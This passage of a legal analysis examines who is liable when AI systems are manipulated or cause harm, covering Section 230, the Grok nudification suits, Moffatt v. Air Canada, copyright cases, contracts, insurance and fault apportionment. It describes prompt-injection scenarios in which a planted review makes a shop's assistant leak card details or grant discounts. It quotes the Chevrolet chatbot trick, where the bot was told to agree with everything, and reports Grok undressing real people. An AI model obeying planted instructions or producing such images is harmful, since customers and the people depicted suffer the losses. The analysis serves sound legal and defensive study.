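Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into national law. In September, Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

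The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, but Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from its presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof. This could make the presumption easier to use and encourage claimants to sue in those countries. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the change is allowed.

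A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline for implementing it, a person injured there by a manipulated AI system has to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

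## Is harmful output the provider's own or the user's?

When an image generator turns someone's photograph into a fake nude, the company that runs it can argue that a user asked for the picture. This matters because a company that only hosts other people's content is often immune from lawsuits over it, while a company that creates content is responsible for it like any other author. A few American trial judges have begun to treat AI output as the provider's own, at least where the system supplied the harmful part, but higher courts have not settled the question.

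### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards and so resembled a publisher. Four years earlier, a rival that did not review its content had escaped liability. Congress thought it perverse to penalise the more careful company, and in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service loses its immunity for content it helped to develop, even if a user had the idea. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal prosecution or intellectual property claims.

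Nearly every website helps its users write something, so courts ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what is unlawful about the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to protect a flat-sharing site from a discrimination claim over users' answers about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site had required those answers. The court did protect the site for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

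A chatbot that composes a new sentence seems to fail this test. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not cover chatbots, according to Reason. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defence when a mother sued it over her son's suicide. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology who worked on the case against the company, told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence would probably fail.

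*The Pipe Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell, however, argues that the protection does extend to generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, where the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as indifferent to the content they carry. The comparison is strained because a chatbot usually generates text rather than passing on a finished post.

### How a system's design could change the answer

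*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that immunity should depend on how each system produces its answers. A system that can only quote existing pages is much like a search engine, and courts have generally protected search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's automatic preview had joined text from two neighbouring court cases, making it look as if Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case of child indecency. A federal appeals court still held Google immune.

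Henderson and colleagues doubt that providers would be immune for every quotation. They describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical website's list of things not to do. The system quoted the website's words but reversed their meaning. *O'Kroley* suggests that a court might grant immunity even then. A system that retrieves several pages and paraphrases them has a weaker claim to immunity, and an ordinary chatbot that writes from what it learned in training has the weakest.

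The user's contribution matters too. If someone pastes in a false accusation against a neighbour and asks the chatbot to improve the grammar, the accusation came from the user, and the developer can reasonably argue that it only passed the accusation on.

If training helps determine whether output is the developer's own, Section 230 would favour less careful developers, as the law did before 1996. A developer that pays contractors to write model answers puts more of its own content into the system, which makes it look more like a publisher. A developer that relies on ratings from the public could claim that the content is largely other people's, but the public can manipulate such a system. In 2016, users steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing offensive posts. Judges can avoid favouring less careful developers by looking only at the harmful part of the output, since training a model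 to refuse requests for bomb recipes contributes nothing to a recipe that it later provides.

Section 230 protects online services, and an open-weight model running on someone's laptop without an internet connection may not be one. Henderson and colleagues think that a website hosting other people's models is probably immune, but that the models' developers may not be.

### Advertisements that Meta helped to write

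Swift (2026) observed in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that in January 2026 it was still unclear which case would make American courts decide whether a model creates content or only hosts it. Two months later Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, addressed the question in a case about fraudulent advertising.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes two suits against Meta by investors who lost money to fraudsters. The fraudsters had talked up obscure Chinese shares and then sold their own holdings. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that a Meta tool, Advantage+ Creative, had used AI to generate some of the images and false text in the advertisements. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss their case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the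 scammers" but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that the fraudsters wrote themselves.

The two rulings are unusually easy to compare because the judge, the date and the type of fraud were the same, but the cases differed in who had allegedly written the harmful words. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the reasoning in *Bouck* unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful advertisement which someone else had generated with its AI tool. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that other courts are also growing reluctant to apply the immunity, at least when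 a defendant asks for dismissal. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet had to prove which sentences Meta's tool wrote.

Seeborg's line between writing and spreading is open to dispute. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a ten-year-old who died attempting a dangerous "challenge", another federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. If recommending a stranger's video can be a company's own speech, composing a new text surely can be too. A New York appeals court took the opposite view of recommendations in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains.

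*Bouck* may also help plaintiffs who must prove that a developer knew about a wrong. Meta argued that only software had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance because of it. Goldman finds this superficial because the judge barely considered when a company should count as knowing what its machines have processed.

Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* in June because a claim that Meta's own false statements led people to buy shares is in substance a securities claim, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Two related suits failed in July for the same reason.

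### Is the output protected speech?

A provider can also argue that the First Amendment protects the output. That argument is stronger if the words are the provider's own, but a provider claiming Section 230 immunity is arguing that they are someone else's. Character.AI avoided this contradiction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became absorbed in conversations with the company's chatbot characters and killed himself. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters to video games and other protected media without explaining, in her view, why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model)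 should count as speech. She left the question open, and the case settled before she had to return to it. OpenAI has since raised a free-speech defence in the Florida State University suits.

Conway's doubt has some force, because nobody at Character.AI chose or even saw the sentences that Setzer read. However, readers can learn from a text that no human meant. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post without relying on any right of the foreign governments that sent it. A court could protect chatbot users in the same way.

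Even if AI output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had murdered three people with the help of a manual called *Hit Man*. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to assist criminals. Henderson and colleagues point out that courts have usually declined to impose liability on less extreme facts, and that a developer will hardly ever intend to assist criminals. They think someone who retrains a model for a harmful purpose is more likely to meet the standard. The First Amendment defence is therefore much more useful to developers than to people who manipulate their models.

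The main argument for protecting developers is that liability would make them suppress lawful information. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books too. A developer that had to pay for every bad answer might stop its model from discussing medicines, weapons or suicide. Anthropic's early biology filter for Fable 5, which sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, shows that companies will accept a good deal of over-blocking even without a court order.

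This argument is strong against strict liability but weaker against negligence, under which a jury can count the loss of lawful answers against a precaution. Its strength also depends on what the system produces. A model that refuses to undress a stranger in a photograph withholds very little information that anyone needs. Henderson and colleagues oppose both general immunity and broad liability, and want courts to examine how each system works.

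### The Grok images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added Grok's image-editing tools to its site. Users soon found that Grok would undress real people in images on request. On January 2, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and the next day discovered that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026).

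The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes a court order that puts the rate at 190 a minute and the share at about 65% of all the images created. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as naked people, so the total is a poor measure of how many images were illegal, though even 1% of it would be 30,000.

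*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk initially laughed at the images and praised X's growth in users. X then put the responsibility on users. Its safety account announced that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it (quoted in *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, Indonesia Tribune, 2026). That comparison treats X as a host, although a person who uploads an illegal picture already has it, and these users had only an ordinary photograph until Grok altered it.

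X later restricted some of the image features to paying customers. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, reports that Virginia's attorney general says this did not stop the abuse. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Techdirt (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, mocks the company for suing a user over a problem it was being sued over itself. The user and the company can both be liable for the same image, so the lawsuits are legally consistent.

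### The victims' lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She says Grok sexualised photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that the company failed to remove the results when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In her complaint, she argues that Grok is defectively designed and, anticipating the Section 230 defence, that what it generates is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reports.

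xAI wants her case moved to Texas under its terms of use. St. Clair's lawyer replies that she had little choice but to interact with Grok, and that these prompts should not bind her to a contract. As *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* explains, the outcome could affect many other victims. On xAI's argument, someone who has never used Grok could become a user, with a user's obligations, by asking it to take down a picture of her.

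The South Carolina woman leads a proposed class action in California. A judge there has refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee also sued in California. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) wrote that their case might test Section 230.

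The most damaging allegation about authorship, made in a class action that Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed that month for child victims, is that xAI instructed Grok in its system prompt to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". If so, the company's own instructions helped produce the images, much as the questionnaire did in *Roommates.com*. It would also be hard to say that users defeated a safeguard that xAI had told Grok to relax.

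### How governments divided the blame

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer-protection laws. Both say the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. Popular AI reports maximum penalties of $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Because the states mainly attack what the companies said about their own product, they largely avoid the dispute over who created the images. But they will need to identify definite assurances. In *Bouck*, Seeborg read Meta's anti-fraud terms as rules for users, not as a promise that Meta would stop fraud.

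*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded that people had made the images by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company's logs should show whether a typical image followed one plain request or a long series of attempts. SpaceX's claim is hard to reconcile with the estimated rate of 190 images a minute in the first weeks. It is more believable about people who kept trying after the company tightened its protections.

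A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1 put the duty directly on companies. It forbade website operators and software developers to let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech, and the US Justice Department supported it. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He described it as a response to the state's conclusion that acting against users after the images have spread "is not enough", and left the free-speech question for later. On October 2 a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

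Minnesota has a useful precedent in *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which its Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. But that law punished the person who shared the image, while the new law restricts a tool that can also make lawful pictures. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI says Grok already has "rigorous protections", and the company has begun suing users who evade them.

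Outside the United States, regulators have mostly examined how X runs its service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that month and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A user's guilt does not excuse a platform from this duty. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X's reports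 had to cover it. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. The act also shields hosts from liability, but only for information that a user provided, so the question of who authored the output could arise in Europe too.

### Provoked output in copyright cases

AI companies give copyright owners the same reply, although Section 230 does not apply to their cases. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, giving examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, and that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that included parts of the articles. The Times answered that it had only been looking for evidence of copying.

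American copyright law gives OpenAI's argument some support, because normally only the party that makes a copy can be a direct infringer. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that when cable customers recorded programmes on the company's remote equipment, the customers made the copies. But those customers chose what to record, whereas OpenAI chose the articles its models learned from. If a user types three paragraphs of an article and ChatGPT supplies the fourth, the fourth did not come from the prompt. In April 2025 the judge let the main claims continue, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users.

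A court in Munich rejected a similar defence on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics, and because OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and run them. The court also found that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI could still appeal.

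### Does the user's effort matter?

The Munich court relied on the simplicity of the prompts. Simple prompts were good evidence because they contained almost none of the lyrics, so the text had to come from the model. Difficult prompts would not necessarily have made the lyrics the users' own. A user who spends a week on a jailbreak made of invented stories and false credentials still supplies none of the resulting bomb recipe. Someone who pastes in an accusation and asks for better grammar supplies everything harmful in the result, with hardly any effort.

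One way to apply the material-contribution test is to remove what the user provided and see how much of the harm remains. None remains in the accusation example, while all of it remains in the bomb recipe example. In the Grok cases, the user provided a face and an idea, and Grok provided the naked body. This method is less useful when the user and the tool both contribute to the same sentence, as the fraudsters and Meta's tool allegedly did.

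Effort matters much more to whether the provider was careless, because a provider can take reasonable care and still run a system that generated all of the harmful text. Effort can also affect how a jury divides blame between a provider and a user who are both liable.

Authorship matters least when an AI system acts instead of producing content. In the shop example, a stranger wrote the planted review, and the shop could probably rely on Section 230 if a customer sued it merely for displaying the review. But this customer is suing because the shop's assistant sent her payment details to a thief. The shop's own system made that transfer, so the shop is not a mere host of it, even though a stranger wrote the review.

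## What does the business that deployed the system owe?

A business that offers its customers an AI assistant owes them reasonable care in protecting their data and in what the assistant tells them, even if another company built the model. The online shop decided what its assistant could read and do, and the customer dealt only with the shop, so she has a stronger claim against the shop than against the developer. The shop's contract with the developer may leave it with nearly the whole loss, and its insurance may not cover that loss.

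### Protecting customers' data

Privacy statutes can compensate the customer for a purely financial loss, which negligence law may not do. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a customer can sue a business whose failure to maintain reasonable security exposed certain unencrypted data, such as a card number together with the code needed to use it. She recovers her actual loss or statutory damages of roughly $100 to $800, whichever is greater, so in principle she could claim the full $100,000. The act applies mainly to larger businesses, so it may not cover a small shop. The shop could also argue that nobody gained unauthorised access to its data, since its own assistant sent the card details. Some federal judges in California have let claims proceed over disclosures that involved no break-in, but the law is unsettled.

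Regulators can also act against a business with weak security. After hackers stole guests' card details from the Wyndham hotel chain, the Federal Trade Commission sued the company, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the commission could treat weak security as an unfair practice. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires a business to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. The regulation also requires the business to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data, so the shop has to check how the developer protects data before sending it any customer data.

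### What counts as reasonable security

No statute lists the steps a business must take against prompt injection, so courts are likely to consult official guidance, which is evidence of reasonable care but does not bind them. The British government's *AI Insights* describes failing to protect users adequately as "a breach of duty". That sentence has no legal force, but a claimant could quote it in court. The guidance recommends checking a model's responses before anyone receives them, building in security at every level, automating tests and commissioning regular audits. It also warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one version of a model to the next. If the shop tested its assistant in March and the developer replaced the model in June, the March results are weak evidence that the assistant was protected against an attack in July.

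In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology lists prompt injection among the security risks in its 2024 profile of generative AI, and suggests testing systems by deliberately attacking them. Ohio gives businesses a defence to tort claims over data breaches if they maintained a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including the institute's own. It is less clear whether a general security programme that did not cover prompt injection would be enough.

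The shop's best evidence would be records made before the attack. They should show who decided that the assistant needed each permission and why, what happened when testers attacked it, and how quickly the shop responded to public warnings like the one about Cline's bot.

David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so the shop can fairly say that no filter would have stopped every attack. But a business that knows strangers can fool its assistant has to justify what it connected the assistant to. This shop would struggle to explain why a program that answers questions about products could also read card numbers.

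### What the assistant tells customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, as the page it linked to made clear. Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought two flights, but the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question, and nobody had manipulated the chatbot.

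Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. People usually cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence, but negligent misrepresentation is an exception, so Moffatt did not need to have suffered an injury.

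The reasoning is persuasive, but the decision carries limited weight. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot this was. The airline also relied on contract terms that it failed to produce, so a company that produced its terms might do better.

*Moffatt* could still help some victims of manipulation. Suppose a planted review makes the shop's assistant tell customers to send their payments to a new bank account. A customer who does so has relied on what the shop's assistant told her, as Moffatt relied on the airline's. She would have to show that the shop was careless, because Rivers did not hold the airline liable for false answers regardless of how careful it had been. The customer whose card details leaked is in a different position, because she did not lose money by believing the assistant.

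A general disclaimer may not protect the shop. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of an airline's website against another. The same reasoning would apply to a shop's statements about its own prices and refunds.

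### A car for one dollar

Someone who tricks a chatbot cannot claim to have relied on it innocently. In December 2023, people discovered that the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, would discuss almost anything. One user instructed it to agree with everything he said and to end its answers with "that's a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies". He then got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, and its reply, quoted in Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, included those words.

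Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that the dealer got the chatbot from Fullpath, a marketing software company that built it on ChatGPT. Fullpath's logs showed people trying for hours to make the chatbot misbehave, mostly without success. Fullpath soon shut it down on that site. No court considered the chatbot's $1 offer, but a dealer would have good grounds in contract law for refusing to honour such an offer.

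An apparent agreement generally does not bind someone if the other side knows he does not mean it. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered for 7 million Pepsi points in a television advertisement. A federal judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

The dealer could also rely on the doctrine of mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's errors led another California dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The state's Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract even though the buyer had not known about the error. A buyer who told the chatbot what to say deserves far less sympathy. He could reply that the dealer accepted the risk of strange answers by installing the chatbot. That argument might work for an innocent customer quoted a slightly low price, but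 it is weak coming from the person who caused the strange answer.

The dealer could not win just by showing that no employee saw the conversation. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that a chatbot cannot make a contract for itself or be anyone's legal agent, because it is not a legal person. But a business can make a contract through one. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, recognises contracts between a person and an automated system. Courts therefore must examine what the person using the chatbot knew.

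That is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades, one company's program traded at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* explains that the exchange could not cancel the trades for mistake. The courts looked at what the programmer had known, since the programs were "deterministic" and did what he had written. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its answers in advance. The Chevrolet case is easier because the buyer typed the instructions himself and knew what he was doing.

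UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has drafted a model law on automated contracting that countries can adopt. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that this article covers interference by third parties. It may become harder to show that the user could not reasonably have expected the action, because a business that has read about dozens of tricked chatbots can reasonably expect somebody to try to trick its own chatbot.

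### When the agent can really pay or sell

The Chevrolet chatbot could only send messages, so the dealer could ignore the $1 offer and wait for someone to sue. If an agent can take payment and dispatch goods, the business has to get the goods back. A contract obtained by fraud is normally voidable, meaning the shop can cancel it. But a fraudster might trick the agent into selling him a laptop for $1, then resell it at a fair price to someone who doesn't know about the fraud. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs sales of goods, that buyer usually keeps the laptop, and the shop has a claim only against the fraudster.

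Real authority also makes a bad bargain more believable. Under agency law, someone who leads others to believe that an agent has authority can be bound by what the agent does, if those others reasonably rely on that belief. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this "ostensible authority". Courts may borrow the idea for AI systems, although these are not agents in that sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises that disputes with third parties depend largely on what those parties knew.

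The shop might privately limit its assistant to 10% discounts, and an outsider might then plant a review telling the assistant to offer everyone 30%. If 200 customers each save an extra $50 before the shop notices, the shop loses $10,000. It would probably have to honour those sales, because shops often cut prices by 30% and the customers had no reason to suspect anything. Most customers could not keep a planted discount of 99%, because they should have realised that something was wrong. Someone who got the 30% discount by pasting in a fake message from the manager could not keep it either, even if the price looked normal.

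The customer may have an agent too. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that books a hotel in France and leaves a note saying the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. The note might give the hotel reason to know of the mistake. Customers can also reverse some transactions under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act if the automated system gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. That rule protects individuals, so it would not help a business whose own agent was tricked.

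Developers leave this risk with the people who use their agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for their agents' actions and for "transactions made on your behalf", and require them to supervise the agents and set suitable limits. If a planted instruction makes such an agent buy a £2,000 camera from an honest seller, the seller can probably hold the user to the sale unless the order looked obviously wrong.

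### What the developer's contract leaves with the deployer

When a model follows a stranger's instructions, standard business contracts mostly put the cost on the shop rather than the developer. They do this through usage rules, caps on liability, and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and its service terms of November 2026.

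| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for users | Deployer answers for all activity under its account and must not let users bypass safeguards | Deployer answers for all activity under its account, and its users must follow the usage policy |
| Claims the developer covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| When that cover lapses | Among other cases, if the deployer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use safety features | Among other cases, if the claim arises from the deployer's inputs, its modifications or technology it added |
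| Claims the deployer covers | Those related to its application, its content or forbidden use | Those related to its inputs and data, or to forbidden use |
| Cap on other liability | What the deployer paid in the 12 months before the event | What the deployer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |

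Suppose the shop pays its developer $12,000 a year. If the shop compensates the customer for her $100,000 loss and then sues the developer under either contract, it can normally recover at most $12,000, and it may recover nothing because both contracts largely exclude indirect losses. If the customer sues the developer instead and wins, the developer can ask the shop to reimburse the full $100,000 and the developer's legal costs, because the $12,000 cap does not apply to indemnities. OpenAI's indemnity applies because the claim concerns the shop's application. Anthropic's applies if the planted review counts as the shop's own input, which it arguably does because the shop's software submitted it to the model.

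The shop has three arguments that could reduce what it owes. Anthropic's indemnity clause does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement. California courts traditionally refuse to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence unless the contract makes this clear. The state also does not allow companies to use a contract to limit their liability for wilful injury. Both contracts require the shop to make these arguments in arbitration.

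OpenAI's rule about disabled safety features removes only the deployer's protection against intellectual property claims. A single user who ignores the safety features can trigger it, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. The deployer has no indemnity for fraud, injury or leaked data, whether or not the rule is triggered. Google Cloud similarly covers third parties' intellectual property claims over training data and output, but the protection for output depends on the customer following responsible AI practices.

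Terms for experimental features are harsher still. OpenAI accepts no liability for these features, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small business generally has to accept the published ones.

None of these clauses binds the shop's customer, who never agreed to them. If a court finds the developer liable to her, the $12,000 cap does not limit what she can collect. The indemnity only affects whether the developer can then recover that money from the shop, and it is worth nothing if the shop is bankrupt.

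### Will insurance pay?

An ordinary American business liability policy covers claims for injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation. It usually would not cover a customer's stolen money. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, which writes policy wording for much of the American market. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI, while a narrower version keeps cover for injury and property damage. For some professional and directors' policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

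Such wording applies regardless of who was to blame. If a stranger's planted instruction causes a fire through the shop's smart heaters, the claim arises out of generative AI, and the shop could lose its cover even if it took every sensible precaution. The exclusions are optional, so two shops with identical assistants may have very different protection.

Cyber and crime policies are more likely to cover the loss, but the parties may again dispute what counts as hacking. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court made an insurer cover nearly $4.8 million that a company's employees had sent to a thief, because the thief's forged emails had manipulated the company's email system. A year earlier, in *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance*, another appeals court had held that merely sending an email was not an unauthorised entry into the recipient's computer. If a shop's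 AI agent paid a thief after reading his email, the shop would cite *Medidata* and its insurer would cite *Taylor & Lieberman*. Some cyber insurers have tried to avoid this dispute. In 2024, for example, Coalition began offering wording that expressly includes security failures caused by AI.

Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. At launch, Armilla's policy paid out only if the system performed worse than the insurer had originally expected. A shop might therefore have trouble claiming if its assistant obeyed one planted review but otherwise worked as well as ever.

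## Who pays when the manipulator cannot?

When the manipulator has vanished, the victim's compensation depends largely on how state law treats the manipulator's share of the fault. The online shop's customer could collect $20,000 in one state and $100,000 in another on the same verdict.

Suppose she overcomes the obstacles to recovering a purely financial loss, and a court finds both the shop, as deployer, and the developer liable. The jury assigns 80% of the fault for her $100,000 loss to the thief, whom nobody can find, 12% to the shop, and 8% to the developer.

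### The same verdict under different rules

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The shop pays $12,000, the developer pays $8,000, and the customer bears the remaining $80,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from either company, even the developer, whose share was only 8%. A company that pays more than its share can demand contribution from the others. A claim against the thief is worthless, so the companies have to divide his share between them. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided an insolvent party's share between two others in proportion to their own fault, which turned shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%.

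Other states compromise. In Texas, a defendant is normally jointly liable only if its share exceeds 50%. The only party above that line here is the thief, so the customer again gets $20,000. Some states instead reallocate a share that the victim cannot collect. If the court does this in proportion to fault, the shop takes on 12/20 of the loss and the developer 8/20:

Shop: $100,000 × 12/20 = $60,000

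Developer: $100,000 × 8/20 = $40,000

State rules differ so much that the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment set out alternative tracks without choosing one. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as stolen money or medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain or grief. The shop's customer could therefore collect the full loss from either company. If California law governs the Tumbler Ridge suits and the families win, OpenAI might owe only a small part of the damages for their grief, because a jury could assign most of the fault to the shooter.

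If the customer was careless too, perhaps because she ignored a warning not to give the assistant her card details, most states reduce her award by her share of the fault. Many bar it once her share reaches 50% or 51%, and a few, such as Maryland, give nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault. Reallocating the thief's share can also cost her money. If the jury assigned 10% of the fault to her, 70% to the thief, 12% to the shop and 8% to the developer, dividing the thief's share proportionally among the other three would leave her bearing a third of the loss.

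### A company that should have guarded against the thief

Section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment could make these percentages almost irrelevant. It applies to anyone who is liable for failing to protect another person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort", such as theft or assault. That defendant owes the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

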